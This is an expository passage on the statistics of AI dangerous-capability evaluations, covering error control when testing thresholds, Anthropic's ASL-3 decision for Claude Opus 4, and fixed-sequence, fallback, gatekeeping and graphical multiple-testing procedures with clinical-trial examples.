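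Scores can also be too high. Anthropic found that its models could do very well on some computational biology tasks by searching the literature or recalling published results, although the tasks were meant to test long analysis with specialised tools. Inflated scores can lead to false declarations that a threshold has been crossed in rule-in tests, and can make rule-out tests more conservative than necessary.

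Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced, tried to account for test scores that understate a model's ability. It required Anthropic to test versions of the model without the safety training that might hide an ability, and to consider the tools, extra training and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. Anthropic also had to allow for improvements in these techniques in the months after testing. The null hypothesis to reject was therefore about what a skilled user could get the model to do, which is harder to rule out than a high score on the day of the test.

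### Claims in both directions

The two sequences on the ladder have separate error budgets, so the proof for one-sided tests applies to each. The proof does not cover a single list of skills where evaluators decide at each step which of two models is better, because they may choose the wrong one.

Two extreme cases show why Grandhi and colleagues can still allow the full alpha for every skill when the results are independent and normally distributed. If the models barely differ on the first skill, the evaluators will name the wrong one up to 2.5% of the time and the right one only about 2.5% of the time. They therefore rarely reach the second skill, and its 5% chance of error brings the total chance of error to only about 2.6%. If the models differ greatly on the first skill, the evaluators almost always reach the second, but they almost never name the wrong model on the first, so the total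 is about 5%.

This reasoning can fail when the results are related, because errors on the second skill may happen mostly in the cases where the evaluators reach it. It can also fail for distributions with very heavy tails, such as the Cauchy, where an extreme result in the wrong direction remains possible even when the true difference is huge. The excess can be small, as in Grandhi and colleagues' Cauchy example, where the error rate is about 5.3%.

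The results of AI evaluations are unlikely to be independent. With two tests whose results are jointly normal, testing each skill at the full alpha is still safe, whatever the correlation. For longer lists, it is safe under certain kinds of positive dependence, where a high result on one test makes high results on the others more likely. If only the results for real differences are known to be related in this way, testing each skill at alpha/2 is enough.

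The choice of cutoff can change the conclusions. Grandhi and colleagues reanalyse a trial of a blood pressure drug in which the p-values for the three highest doses are 0.0008, 0.0135 and 0.0197. At a constant cutoff of either 0.05 or 0.025, all three doses are significantly better than the placebo. If the cutoff starts at 0.05 and halves at each step, the third dose fails because 0.0197 is above 0.0125.

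### The decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which were stronger than the ASL-2 safeguards it had used for all its previous models. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop them.

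Under version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the first threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. If it could not show this, it had to apply ASL-3 safeguards and carry out a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had determined that Claude Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. It had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3, but could not rule it out. If the levels are taken from the highest down, this is a rule-out sequence that succeeds at ASL-4 and stops at ASL-3. For Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, Anthropic ruled out both levels and kept the ASL-2 safeguards. In its announcement, Anthropic described the ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 as erring on the side of caution, and wrote that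 it might remove them if it later concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

In one test for ASL-3, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The group with ordinary internet resources scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic had judged that the risk would stay acceptable if a model raised scores by a factor of 2.8 or less. The factor for Opus 4 was 2.53, which the company considered too close to 2.8 to rule out ASL-3. For Sonnet 4 it was 1.70, which the company considered low enough.

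A rough calculation supports both judgments. Anthropic gives margins of ±13 percentage points for the control and Opus 4 groups and ±11 for the Sonnet 4 group. If these are standard deviations among participants, and each group had nine people, the 95% upper bound on the factor is about 3.4 for Opus 4 and 2.3 for Sonnet 4, so only Sonnet 4's bound is below 2.8. If the margins are standard errors, neither bound is below 2.8.

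Another test, made up of two long virology tasks, had the same three zones as the 20-task example. A score below 50% counted towards ruling out ASL-3, a score above 80% counted towards declaring the threshold crossed, and anything in between called for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, while Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 64%. Sonnet 4 was in the undecided zone on both tasks, and Anthropic cleared it on the evidence as a whole.

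The policy departed from the descending order by requiring Anthropic to try to rule out the lower threshold first, and to examine the higher one separately only if that failed. A model past the higher threshold could therefore be falsely cleared at either step. If each test had a 5% error rate and the results were independent, the overall chance of a false clearance could reach 9.75%. In practice, a model that capable should rarely do badly enough on the lower test to pass as safe. On the invented ladder, a model that succeeds on 70% of 24-hour tasks has less than a 0.01% chance of completing 5 or fewer out of 20. Still, evaluators could restore the guarantee by ruling out the higher threshold before they clear a model of the lower one.

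The evidence for ruling out ASL-4 was also less developed. One set of biology questions had no clear passing score, so Anthropic treated the results as weak evidence. An outside expert questioned the model for two days and concluded that it was unlikely to give other experts a substantially concerning amount of help. A descending sequence starts at the highest threshold, where evaluators may have the least experience recognizing a dangerous result.

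### Which error deserves the budget

If a developer adds safeguards only after a rule-in test succeeds, alpha limits the rate of false alarms, in which a model gets safeguards it doesn't need. If the developer adds safeguards unless a rule-out test succeeds, alpha limits the rate of false clearances, in which a dangerous model gets no safeguards. The two policies differ only when neither test succeeds, but that can be most of the time. On the 20-task test, a model that succeeds on 70% of 8-hour tasks goes without safeguards 58% of the time under the first policy and almost never under the second. But under the second policy, a model that succeeds on 30% of the tasks gets unnecessary safeguards 58% of the time.

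A developer can remove unnecessary safeguards later, as Anthropic said it might for Opus 4, but nobody can undo an attack or recover a stolen model. This is a strong reason to put more effort into preventing false clearances. Hsu and Berger argue that for decisions about safe and effective doses, the probability of a wrong decision matters most, and that it does not always equal the familywise error rate. For a dangerous AI model, the most worrying wrong decision is usually to release it without adequate safeguards.

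False alarms still do harm, because safeguards can block legitimate requests, as Anthropic expected of the filters it added for Opus 4. A rule-out policy can also stop being informative as models improve. Both Claude 4 models did too well on a data-processing task for Anthropic to keep using it for rule-outs, and even the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the average expert on a set of virology questions. If evaluators run out of tests that a harmless model would fail, they will have to treat every new model as dangerous, regardless of its actual capabilities.

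Evaluators can limit both errors without allowing the same chance of each. With the 27-hour estimate, they could allow a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of a false clearance. The lower bound would then be 13 hours and the upper bound 68, which would leave the conclusions unchanged. If they allowed only a 0.1% chance of a false clearance, the upper bound would be 93 hours and they could no longer rule out the 80-hour threshold. They would then have to get a more precise estimate or apply the 80-hour safeguards to a model that has probably not reached half that level.

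### Whether to correct at all

Some researchers reject adjustments for multiple comparisons, which apply a stricter standard when more tests are run. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in a 1990 paper that they are not needed. Adjustments reduce false positives but cause more real effects to be missed, and he thought the usual justification for them assumed that chance explains everything until proven otherwise. He wrote that scientists study a world with regular laws and should not penalise themselves for following leads that may turn out to be wrong.

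The psychologist Mark Rubin has a narrower objection. In *When to adjust alpha during multiple testing* (2021), he argues that a correction is appropriate when researchers will make a joint claim if at least one test is significant. It is not needed when they require every test to be significant, or when they draw a separate conclusion from each test. For example, a researcher might test whether men drink more than women, young people more than older people, and the English more than Italians. Unless the researcher wants to claim that at least one of these is true, Rubin sees no reason to control the familywise error rate, because researchers need not worry about "erroneous answers to questions that they are not asking". In *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024), he calls it a fallacy to use an error rate for a family of tests to draw conclusions about individual hypotheses.

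Capability thresholds often fit this description. If crossing a biology threshold leads to filters on biology questions and crossing a cybersecurity threshold leads to monitoring for hacking, a false alarm in one area does not worsen the decision in the other. Testing each threshold at 0.05 gives each decision a 5% false-alarm rate. Dividing alpha between them would make evaluators miss more real crossings in biology just because they also tested cybersecurity.

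But different thresholds can have the same consequences. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the same ASL-3 security standard applied to models that could help novices with weapons and to models that could replace an entry-level researcher at the company. If a developer with such a policy relied on rule-in tests, a false declaration at either threshold would impose the same security measures. With two independent tests at 0.05, the chance of at least one false declaration is up to 9.75%. The developer is then asking whether the model has crossed at least one threshold, so by Rubin's own criterion it should correct for the two tests.

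Rule-out tests often need no correction for multiple testing, even when one decision depends on several of them. Suppose a developer will release a model without extra safeguards only if it rules out all six of its thresholds. If the model has in fact crossed one of them, the developer can clear it only by wrongly ruling out that threshold, which happens at most 5% of the time. However, requiring all six results makes it harder to clear a model that is below every threshold. If each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, such a model will pass all six only 26% of the time.

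Rothman's argument about chance is weaker against strong control, which limits false declarations even for a model that has crossed most of its thresholds. His point about missed effects is harder to answer, because a stricter cutoff always reduces power for a fixed number of tasks. The case for correcting for multiple tests is therefore weak when thresholds have separate safeguards, unless someone is accountable for the whole set of declarations, or evaluators run many tests and then emphasise the significant ones.

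People have much less reason to disagree about corrections for multiple testing when thresholds are ordered, because the fixed sequence already tests every threshold at the full alpha. Someone who rejects corrections would use the same cutoffs and object only to stopping after the first failure. If all the tests use a single estimate, stopping makes no difference to the results.

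## What a failed gate costs

Evaluators can test every threshold in a fixed sequence at the full alpha because they agree to stop at the first failure, but stopping can make them miss thresholds the model has crossed. Suppose alpha is 0.05 and the p-values are 0.06 at 8 hours, 0.001 at 24, 0.001 at 80 and 0.20 at 160. Evaluators using a fixed sequence stop at 8 hours, because 0.06 is above 0.05, and declare no thresholds crossed despite the very strong results at 24 and 80. Under Holm's procedure, they compare the two values of 0.001 with 0.0125 and 0.0167, declare the 24- and 80-hour thresholds crossed, and stop at 0.06, which is above 0.025. They can also declare the 8-hour threshold crossed, since a model past 24 hours is also past 8.

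In a rule-in policy, a failed gate can leave a capable model without safeguards. A rule-out sequence starts at the highest threshold, so a failure at 160 hours leaves every threshold undecided, and the developer may keep safeguards that the model does not need.

The FDA's 2017 draft guidance on multiple endpoints calls accepting a strong result after a failed gate a "post hoc rescue". Doing so would raise the error rate, so researchers who want a second chance must set aside some alpha for it in advance.

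### The fallback procedure

The fallback procedure does this. Brian Wiens proposed it in 2003, and Wiens and Dmitrienko (2005), in *The Fallback Procedure for Evaluating a Single Family of Hypotheses*, developed it further. Evaluators fix an order and divide alpha among the nulls, so that null number *i* has a share *w_i*α and the shares add up to alpha. They test the first null at its own share. After that, the level for each null depends on the result just before it:

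- If they rejected the previous null, α_*i* = *w_i*α + α_(*i*−1).
- If they did not, α_*i* = *w_i*α.

If the evaluators split 0.05 equally among the four thresholds, each gets 0.0125. The 8-hour test fails because its p-value of 0.06 is above 0.0125, and its share is lost. The 24-hour test has a p-value of 0.001, so the evaluators reject its null and carry its 0.0125 forward. They then test 80 hours at 0.025 and reject that null too, with a p-value of 0.001. This lets them test 160 hours at 0.0375, but that test fails with a p-value of 0.20. The procedure rejects the same two nulls as Holm's.

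The proof takes the true nulls in order. Until the evaluators make a false declaration, they have rejected none of the true nulls they have tested, and each time they failed to reject one, they lost the alpha carried up to that point. The level for a true null can therefore include only its own share and the shares of any false nulls since the previous true one. No share counts towards two true nulls, so their levels add up to at most alpha, and the chance of a false declaration is therefore at most alpha. Wiens and Dmitrienko prove the same result by showing that the fallback procedure is a form of closed testing.

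They also make the procedure more powerful by using alpha that the basic rule leaves unused. If the p-value at 160 hours were 0.03, the evaluators would reject that null at 0.0375, leaving only the 8-hour null. Closed testing would then let them test the 8-hour null at 0.05, but under the basic rule they test it only once, at 0.0125.

The fixed sequence is the special case in which the first null gets all the alpha (Tamhane, 2011, *Multiple Comparisons for Multiple Endpoints and Multiple Doses*). According to the FDA's draft, researchers usually give the first endpoint most of it. The draft describes a heart trial large enough to detect an effect on exercise capacity but probably too small to detect one on deaths. The researchers test exercise capacity at 0.04 and keep 0.01 for deaths. If the first test succeeds, they test deaths at 0.05. If it fails, they can still claim an effect on deaths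 with a p-value of 0.01 or less.

An ordered method can also reject nulls that Holm's procedure does not. Tamhane uses modified data from a heart trial, where alpha is 0.025 and the p-values for the first and second endpoints are 0.018 and 0.014. Holm's procedure rejects neither null, because the smaller p-value is above 0.0125. The fixed sequence rejects both. So does a fallback procedure that gives 80% of alpha to the first endpoint, because 0.018 is below 0.020 and the second endpoint is then tested at the full 0.025.

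### Sequences that allow some failures

Another remedy is to let the sequence continue after a failure. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Fixed Sequence Multiple Testing* (2016) describes sequences that stop at the *k*-th failure, with *k* chosen in advance. The ordinary fixed sequence is the case *k* = 1. Its procedures limit the expected share of declarations that are false, a weaker guarantee than familywise control. According to the paper, Hommel and Kropf used the same idea in 2005 to control the familywise error rate.

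A simple version with familywise control tests every null at α/2 and stops at the second failure to reject. Any false declaration must include the first or second true null tested, because testing stops if neither is rejected. Each of those two tests has at most a 2.5% chance of error, so the chance of any false declaration is at most 5%. On the example p-values, 0.06 fails at 0.025, both values of 0.001 pass, and 0.20 is the second failure, so this method also rejects two nulls.

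More flexible versions let the cutoffs depend on how many rejections and failures have occurred so far. *On generalized fixed sequence procedures for controlling the FWER* (2015) gives three such procedures and proves that they control the familywise error rate however the results are related. Each is a form of closed testing, and evaluators can increase its power if they know how pairs of results are correlated. The three familywise procedures in the software package *FixSeqMTP* (Zhu and Guo, 2017) never stop because of failures.

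*Graphical approaches for the control of generalised error rates* (2020) shows that a failed gate remains a problem even if evaluators relax the error rate, for example by accepting one false declaration and limiting only the chance of two or more. In the paper's most natural extension of the fixed sequence, evaluators who accept one false declaration can test the first two nulls at the full alpha but can never test the others.

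### How much power a sequence loses

Fixed-sequence testing stops at the first failure, so the chance of declaring a later threshold crossed depends on how likely the earlier tests are to succeed. Suppose a model has crossed four unrelated thresholds, and four independent one-sided tests each have power of 0.80 at the 0.05 level. The evaluators declare the first threshold crossed 80% of the time. They declare the second crossed only if both tests succeed, which happens 64% of the time (0.80 × 0.80). The chances are 51% for the third and 41% for the fourth.

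Bonferroni's procedure runs each test at 0.0125. If the test statistics are normally distributed, power falls from 0.80 to about 0.60, but it is the same for every threshold. The fixed sequence is therefore more powerful for the first two thresholds and less powerful for the last two. The table also covers the other procedures, including an unequal fallback that gives 0.035 to the first threshold and 0.005 to each of the others.

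| Procedure | First threshold | Second | Third | Fourth | At least one | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% | 80% | 41% |
| Bonferroni | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 97% | 13% |
| Holm | 71% | 71% | 71% | 71% | 97% | 37% |
| Fallback, equal shares | 60% | 66% | 69% | 71% | 97% | 25% |
| Fallback, 0.035 for the first | 75% | 69% | 66% | 64% | 96% | 36% |
| Stop at the second failure | 70% | 70% | 64% | 55% | 91% | 24% |

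Holm's procedure does better than the fixed sequence at every threshold after the first. The fixed sequence has the best chance of finding all four crossings, but it misses all four 20% of the time, compared with 3% for Holm. The unequal fallback is a good compromise. It lowers the chance of finding the first crossing by five percentage points and raises the chance of finding the fourth from 41% to 64%.

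Because a failed gate ends testing, a fixed sequence also doesn't always need fewer tasks than Bonferroni's procedure. If the model succeeds on 70% of the tasks for every threshold, 37 tasks per threshold give 80% power at any step the evaluators reach, but an earlier failed test may stop them from reaching it. An 80% chance of declaring the fourth threshold crossed requires an 80% chance that all four tests succeed, which takes about 61 tasks per threshold. Bonferroni's procedure needs 57 to have an 80% chance of detecting any given crossing. For an 80% chance of declaring all four thresholds crossed, the fixed sequence needs the same 61 tasks per threshold, while Bonferroni's procedure needs about 87.

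Testing in a fixed order can similarly reduce the number of patients a clinical trial needs when researchers want every test to succeed. *An order restricted multi-arm multi-stage clinical trial design* compares designs for a trial of two treatments and a control, each with 80% power to reject both null hypotheses. A single-stage trial needs 192 patients if it tests the treatments in a fixed order, and 231 if it corrects for testing both.

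Assuming equal power at every step also puts the fixed sequence at a disadvantage, because on a real ladder a model that has crossed the 80-hour threshold should pass the 8-hour test easily. Suppose the tests have power of 0.99 at 8 hours, 0.95 at 24 and 0.80 at 80, and the model has not crossed the 160-hour threshold. The fixed sequence then has a 99%, 94% and 75% chance of declaring the first three thresholds crossed, compared with 96%, 85% and 60% for Bonferroni. Under Holm's procedure, no cutoff can rise above 0.025 while the 160-hour null remains, which limits the chances to about 98%, 91% and 70%. When difficulty rises along the list as expected, the fixed sequence is better at every threshold the model has crossed.

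Trials of several doses usually have an order of this kind. *Closed MCP-Mod for Pairwise Comparisons of Several Doses With a Control* tests a method that uses assumed shapes for the relationship between dose and effect. When one of those shapes is correct, the method has more power than its competitors in most simulated scenarios. Only the fixed sequence, starting at the highest dose, sometimes has equal or slightly higher power.

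If the first null hypothesis on the list is true, evaluators will almost never get to test the rest. *Weighted false discovery rate controlling procedures for clinical trials* simulates trials with one primary endpoint, which acts as the gate, and between 2 and 32 secondary endpoints. When the drug has no effect on the primary endpoint, the power to detect an effect on any secondary endpoint is at most alpha, however large that effect is. The two alternative procedures in the simulation have much more power, and they still have more when the drug has only a small effect on the primary endpoint.

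### When one measurement serves every threshold

The loss disappears if evaluators test every threshold against a single estimate of the model's time horizon. The p-values then always rise with the threshold, so a p-value of 0.06 cannot be followed by one of 0.001.

With the earlier standard error of 0.4 on the log scale, a model whose true time horizon is about 216 hours has an 80% chance of passing the 80-hour test at the 0.05 level. Its chance of passing the 8-, 24- and 80-hour tests in sequence is also 80%, because it passes the first two whenever it passes the third. Holm's procedure would detect the 80-hour crossing about 70% of the time and Bonferroni's 60%. The losses in the table come from independent errors, which add a separate chance of failure at each step.

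Evaluators with separate tasks for each threshold can recover some of this advantage. In the opening example, they tested "below 8 hours" with the 8-hour tasks alone. But any model below 8 hours is also below 24, so a p-value of 0.001 for "below 24 hours" is also strong evidence against "below 8 hours". The evaluators could instead plan to reject "below 8 hours" if any of the four p-values is at most 0.0125. For "below 24 hours", they would use the remaining three p-values and a cutoff of 0.0167, and for "below 80 hours", the last two and a cutoff of 0.025. Each test is valid at the 0.05 level, so the procedure is still a fixed sequence at the full alpha. With the example p-values, they would declare the 8-, 24- and 80-hour thresholds crossed.

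Splitting the significance level makes it harder to detect a model that has crossed only the 8-hour threshold, because the p-value for its 8-hour result must now be 0.0125 or lower. Evaluators can reduce this problem by giving the 8-hour tasks a larger share of the significance level. The method also depends on success falling as tasks get longer, and it does not work for unrelated thresholds. For example, strong evidence that a model can help with cyberattacks is not evidence that it has crossed a biology threshold.

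### Small task suites

With few tasks, dividing alpha may not reduce a test's power. Suppose evaluators have only 10 tasks per threshold, and the null is that the model succeeds on at most half of them. A model that succeeds exactly half the time gets 8 or more right 5.5% of the time, which is slightly too often for a test at 0.05, and 9 or more right 1.1% of the time. The evaluators therefore need 9 successes whether they test at 0.05 or at Bonferroni's share of 0.0125.

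Both procedures use the same cutoff here, so the fixed sequence has no advantage to offset its stopping rule. A model with a true success rate of 80% scores 9 or 10 out of 10 in 38% of evaluations. If it has that rate at all four thresholds and the results are independent, Bonferroni's procedure detects each crossing 38% of the time. The fixed sequence detects the first crossing 38% of the time, the second 14%, the third 5% and the fourth 2%. With five thresholds, Bonferroni tests each one at the 0.01 level, which requires a perfect score, and this model achieves that 11% of the time.

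The test at the 0.05 level has an actual error rate of 1.1%, so four such tests have a total error rate of at most 4.3%. Evaluators could use more of the allowed error rate by switching to the mid-p-value, which counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. For 8 successes out of 10, the mid-p-value is 0.033, so they would declare the threshold crossed. The model's chance of passing would rise to 68%, but the test's actual error rate would rise to 5.5%, slightly over the limit.

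*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tests corrections for multiple comparisons on small language model evaluations. It also introduces evalstats, a software package that chooses statistical methods for such evaluations and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo simulated groups of 3, 5, 10 or 20 models, prompts or agents that had all attempted the same items, and compared every pair in each group. Scores were pass or fail, continuous between 0 and 1, or ratings from 1 to 5. The simulated data included pass rates from 2% to 98%, many degrees of correlation, and true differences ranging from none to moderate. Arawjo ran 500 simulations for each combination of conditions and also drew small samples from real benchmark results.

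The table shows the familywise error rate (the target is at most 5%) and the chance of finding the best model significantly different from every other model. The results are averages over all sample sizes, which range from 15 to 1,000 items in the synthetic data and from 10 to 100 in the real data.

| Data | Error rate, Holm and Bonferroni | Power, Bonferroni | Power, Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, pass or fail | 2.3% | 21.0% | 21.9% |
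| Synthetic, continuous | 3.1% | 39.3% | 40.5% |
| Synthetic, ratings from 1 to 5 | 2.9% | 38.2% | 39.4% |
| Real benchmarks, pass or fail | 2.0% | 12.0% | 13.4% |

The two procedures have the same error rate because they use the same cutoff for the smallest p-value. Holm's power is only about one percentage point higher.

Both procedures stay well below the allowed error rate in small samples. On synthetic pass-or-fail data, the error rate is 0.2% with 15 items, 1.0% with 30, 2.6% with 100 and 3.8% with 1,000. This is partly because small counts allow few possible p-values, as in the 10-task example. Comparisons that share items are also correlated, which Holm and Bonferroni don't account for. For 30 or more items, Arawjo generally recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure, which does. It raises the error rate on synthetic pass-or-fail data to 3.5% and the power to 22.8%.

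For smaller samples, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure, a version of Holm's that uses logical relations between the nulls. If models A and B differ, C cannot equal both, so at most one of the two remaining nulls can be true. Evaluators can therefore test both at the full alpha, by the same logic as Rosenbaum's rule. On the real benchmark data, Shaffer's procedure has 15.1% power with the same error rate as Holm's.

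Arawjo's simulations suggest that on small suites, the number of items matters much more than the choice between Holm and Bonferroni. However, Arawjo did not test a fixed sequence, and the simulations compared models with one another, which is a different problem from comparing one model with a threshold.

### Different orders, different conclusions

The order of a fixed sequence can change the conclusions drawn from the same data. In an example from the FDA's draft, three endpoints have p-values of 0.045 (A), 0.016 (B) and 0.065 (C). If the researchers planned to test C first, the trial fails completely. If they planned the order B, A, C or A, B, C, they can claim effects on both A and B. Bonferroni's and Holm's procedures, which need no planned order, both find an effect only on B.

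Simon Gates made this criticism in a message that the statistician Andrew Gelman published on his blog. Gates was writing about a paper in the medical journal *JAMA* on correcting for multiple tests, and the trial it discussed. He objected that researchers could get different conclusions "just by listing the outcomes in a different order", and that they might spend much effort collecting data on outcomes they never analysed. Gelman agreed that the focus on significance was a mistake. He thought the aim should be to learn, and to make accurate predictions and good decisions about treatments.

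The usual reply is that researchers cannot choose among these conclusions, because they must fix the order before seeing the data. The error rate applies to the whole plan, and any plan fixed in advance has at most a 5% chance of a false declaration. Other choices made in advance, such as how to divide the 5% among the tests in an unequal Bonferroni correction, can also change the conclusion.

This reply answers the charge that researchers can manipulate the result, but only if outsiders can check that the order was chosen in advance. It does not fully answer Gates. Two careful teams could have identical data on a model and reach different conclusions about its cybersecurity ability only because one of them tested biology first, even though the order reflects the teams' priorities and not what the model can do.

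The objection is much weaker for nested thresholds, such as those on the ladder, because their order follows from logic. One reader of Gelman's blog suggested using naturally nested hypotheses, as Rosenbaum does. Another thought gatekeeping was very clever when the later tests are impossible or irrelevant unless the earlier null is false.

For unrelated thresholds, evaluators can reduce the problem by reporting every estimate and its uncertainty, including those after the sequence stops. The stopping rule limits only what they can declare at the stated error rate. A developer that sees a p-value of 0.001 for a threshold after a failed gate can still add safeguards as a precaution or run a new test. Gates's complaint about wasted data would then no longer apply.

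### Choosing an order

According to the FDA's final guidance, researchers often rank endpoints by clinical relevance or by likelihood of success, and often cannot know the best order in advance. The two criteria may conflict. For example, AI evaluators might care most about a biology threshold but expect a clearer result in cybersecurity.

If the tests are independent, a simple rule combines the two. Suppose two neighbouring tests have chances *a* and *b* of succeeding, and detecting the crossings is worth *u* and *v*. Starting with the first test gives an expected value of *ua* + *vab*, and starting with the other gives *vb* + *uab*. The chance of getting through both tests is *ab* either way, so the choice does not affect the rest of the list. The first test should come first if

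*u* × *a*/(1 − *a*) > *v* × *b*/(1 − *b*).

Evaluators should therefore rank thresholds by importance multiplied by the odds that the test will succeed, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If biology is three times as important as cybersecurity, and the tests have 60% and 80% chances of success, the scores are 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 and 1 × 4 = 4, so biology goes first. If the biology test had a 50% chance, its score would be 3 and cybersecurity would go first. When evaluators estimate these chances, they have to allow for the possibility that the model has not crossed the threshold. When all thresholds are equally important, the test most likely to succeed goes first.

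The evaluators have to estimate these chances before testing, perhaps from earlier models or a separate set of tasks. If they doubt the power of the first test, they can use a fallback procedure, which Wiens and Dmitrienko consider a viable alternative to the fixed sequence in that case. Tamhane notes that either procedure can be more powerful, depending on the true effects and on how the fallback divides alpha.

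Evaluators can also make the first gate less likely to fail by giving it more tasks. In the example with four independent tests, raising the power of the first from 0.80 to 0.95 increases the chance of detection at every threshold by about a fifth, from 41% to 49% at the fourth. This takes about 26 extra tasks for a model that succeeds on 70% of tasks. The first gate in a rule-in sequence also has the shortest tasks on the ladder. A skilled person would need 208 hours to work through 26 extra 8-hour tasks once, and 4,160 hours for as many 160-hour tasks.

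## Gatekeeping families and graphical procedures

Many sets of thresholds branch, so no single order suits them. A developer might have a lower and a higher threshold in each of two areas, biology and cybersecurity. The lower threshold comes first in each area, but the areas themselves have no set order. If evaluators put all four thresholds in one fixed sequence, failing to reject a null hypothesis in biology could stop them from rejecting any in cybersecurity. Gatekeeping procedures group the null hypotheses into families and set rules for when evaluators may move from one family to the next.

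### Serial, parallel and tree gates

In serial gatekeeping, evaluators test the second family only if they reject every null in the first. Suppose the first family has the two lower thresholds and the second has the two higher ones. The evaluators test the lower thresholds with Holm's procedure at 0.05. If they declare both crossed, they test the higher thresholds the same way, again at 0.05.

Evaluators can test each family at the full alpha for the same reason as in a fixed sequence. If any null in the first family is true, they can reach the second family only after making a false declaration.

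The FDA describes serial gates for trials in which a drug has to succeed on every primary endpoint. Lecture slides from the New Jersey Institute of Technology give the example of Alzheimer's disease, where a drug generally has to improve both a score on cognitive tests and a clinician's overall impression of the patient. The slides add that this kind of gate is sometimes too strict. A serial gate would be too strict for many AI models. If a model is excellent at hacking but weak in biology, evaluators using a serial gate would never test it against the higher cybersecurity threshold.

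In parallel gatekeeping, evaluators move on to the next family if they reject at least one null hypothesis in the first. The terms "serial" and "parallel" come from engineering, where a system with parts in series fails if any part fails, and a system with parts in parallel works as long as one part does.

Evaluators cannot use Holm's ordinary procedure in a parallel gate. Suppose a model is far past the lower cybersecurity threshold, but is right at the edge of the lower biology threshold and the higher cybersecurity threshold without having crossed either. Under Holm's procedure, the evaluators reject the lower cybersecurity null at 0.025 and then test the lower biology null at 0.05. That null is true, so this test alone can reach the 5% limit on the overall error rate. But the first rejection has already opened the gate, so any alpha used to test the higher cybersecurity null can push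 the error rate over the limit. If the evaluators test it at 0.025 and the results are independent, their chance of at least one false declaration is 1 − 0.95 × 0.975, or 7.4%.

Holm's procedure reuses the alpha from each rejection within the family, so it can pass alpha to the next family only after rejecting every null in the first, which makes the gate serial. Under Bonferroni's procedure, the evaluators test both lower thresholds at 0.025 and never raise either cutoff, so each rejection leaves alpha for the next family. When they reject the cybersecurity null, they pass its 0.025 to the second family, and the biology null keeps its own 0.025. The total alpha for the two true nulls is 0.05.

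The FDA also allows the truncated Holm method, whose cutoffs lie between those of the Bonferroni and Holm procedures. With cutoffs halfway between the two, the evaluators test the first null at 0.025 and, if they reject it, the second at 0.0375. If they fail to reject the second, they have 0.0125 left for the next family. Compared with Bonferroni, this makes the remaining lower threshold easier to declare and the higher thresholds harder.

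In tree gatekeeping, each null has its own conditions for being tested. The FDA's example is a trial that compares a new treatment with a standard one on two endpoints. Researchers first test whether the new treatment is non-inferior on endpoint 1. If it is, they can test for superiority on endpoint 1 and non-inferiority on endpoint 2. They test for superiority on endpoint 2 only after showing non-inferiority there. The FDA requires them to split alpha where the path branches, because both of the next nulls could be true at once. Evaluators could use a similar tree for AI thresholds and test the higher threshold in each area only after declaring the lower one crossed.

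### The graphical procedure

With more families and branches, it becomes hard to see how much alpha each test should get. In 2009, the statisticians Bretz, Maurer, Brannath and Posch published a method that keeps track of it with a diagram. Each null is a node, and arrows between the nodes show where alpha goes after a rejection. Before seeing any results, evaluators choose two sets of numbers:

- Each null *i* gets an initial share α_*i*, and the shares add up to at most alpha.
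- Each arrow from null *i* to null *j* gets a weight *g_ij* between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of *i*'s share that goes to *j* if the evaluators reject *i*. The weights on the arrows leaving a node add up to at most 1, and no arrow leads from a node back to itself.

They then repeat three steps:

1. Find any null with a p-value at or below its current share, and reject it. If there is none, stop.
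2. Move the share of the rejected null *i* along its arrows, so that the new α_*j* = α_*j* + α_*i* × *g_ij* for every remaining null *j*.
3. Remove *i* from the graph and rewire the arrows. For every two remaining nulls *j* and *k*, the new *g_jk* = (*g_jk* + *g_ji* × *g_ik*) / (1 − *g_ji* × *g_ij*). If the denominator is zero, the new weight is zero.

The rewiring formula preserves the routes that went through the removed node *i*. The first term in the numerator is the share of alpha that goes directly from *j* to *k*, and the second is the share that would have gone from *j* to *k* through *i*. Some alpha might also have gone from *j* to *i* and back, and *j* would then have sent it out again in the same proportions. The fraction that returns on each trip is *g_ji* × *g_ij*, and dividing by one minus this fraction adds up all the trips.

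The rewiring after a rejection never increases the total alpha, which stays the same if the weights leaving the rejected node add up to 1 and falls if they add up to less. When several nulls qualify for rejection, the evaluators can start with any of them and the final set of rejections will be the same.

### An early-warning gate with two branches

Suppose a developer has an early-warning threshold, A, and two higher thresholds, B and C, with no order between them. The evaluators initially assign the full alpha of 0.05 to A. If they reject A's null hypothesis, they move half of that alpha to B and half to C. If they then reject the null hypothesis for either B or C, they move all of its alpha to the other.

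The p-values are 0.02 for A, 0.04 for B and 0.01 for C. The evaluators begin with A, since the other two have no alpha yet. They reject A's null because 0.02 is below 0.05, then split its alpha equally between B and C, giving each 0.025. B's p-value is too high for that share, but C's is low enough, so they reject C's null and pass its 0.025 to B. B now has 0.05, which is above its p-value of 0.04, so the evaluators reject B's null too and declare all three thresholds crossed.

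The evaluators could reject B's null only after rejecting C's. If they had tested A, B and C once each, in that order, they would have failed to reject B's null. In a graphical procedure, a null that isn't rejected stays in the graph, and the evaluators test it again whenever its share of alpha grows, so the outcome doesn't depend on where they start. The second test of B compares the same p-value with a higher cutoff and requires no new data.

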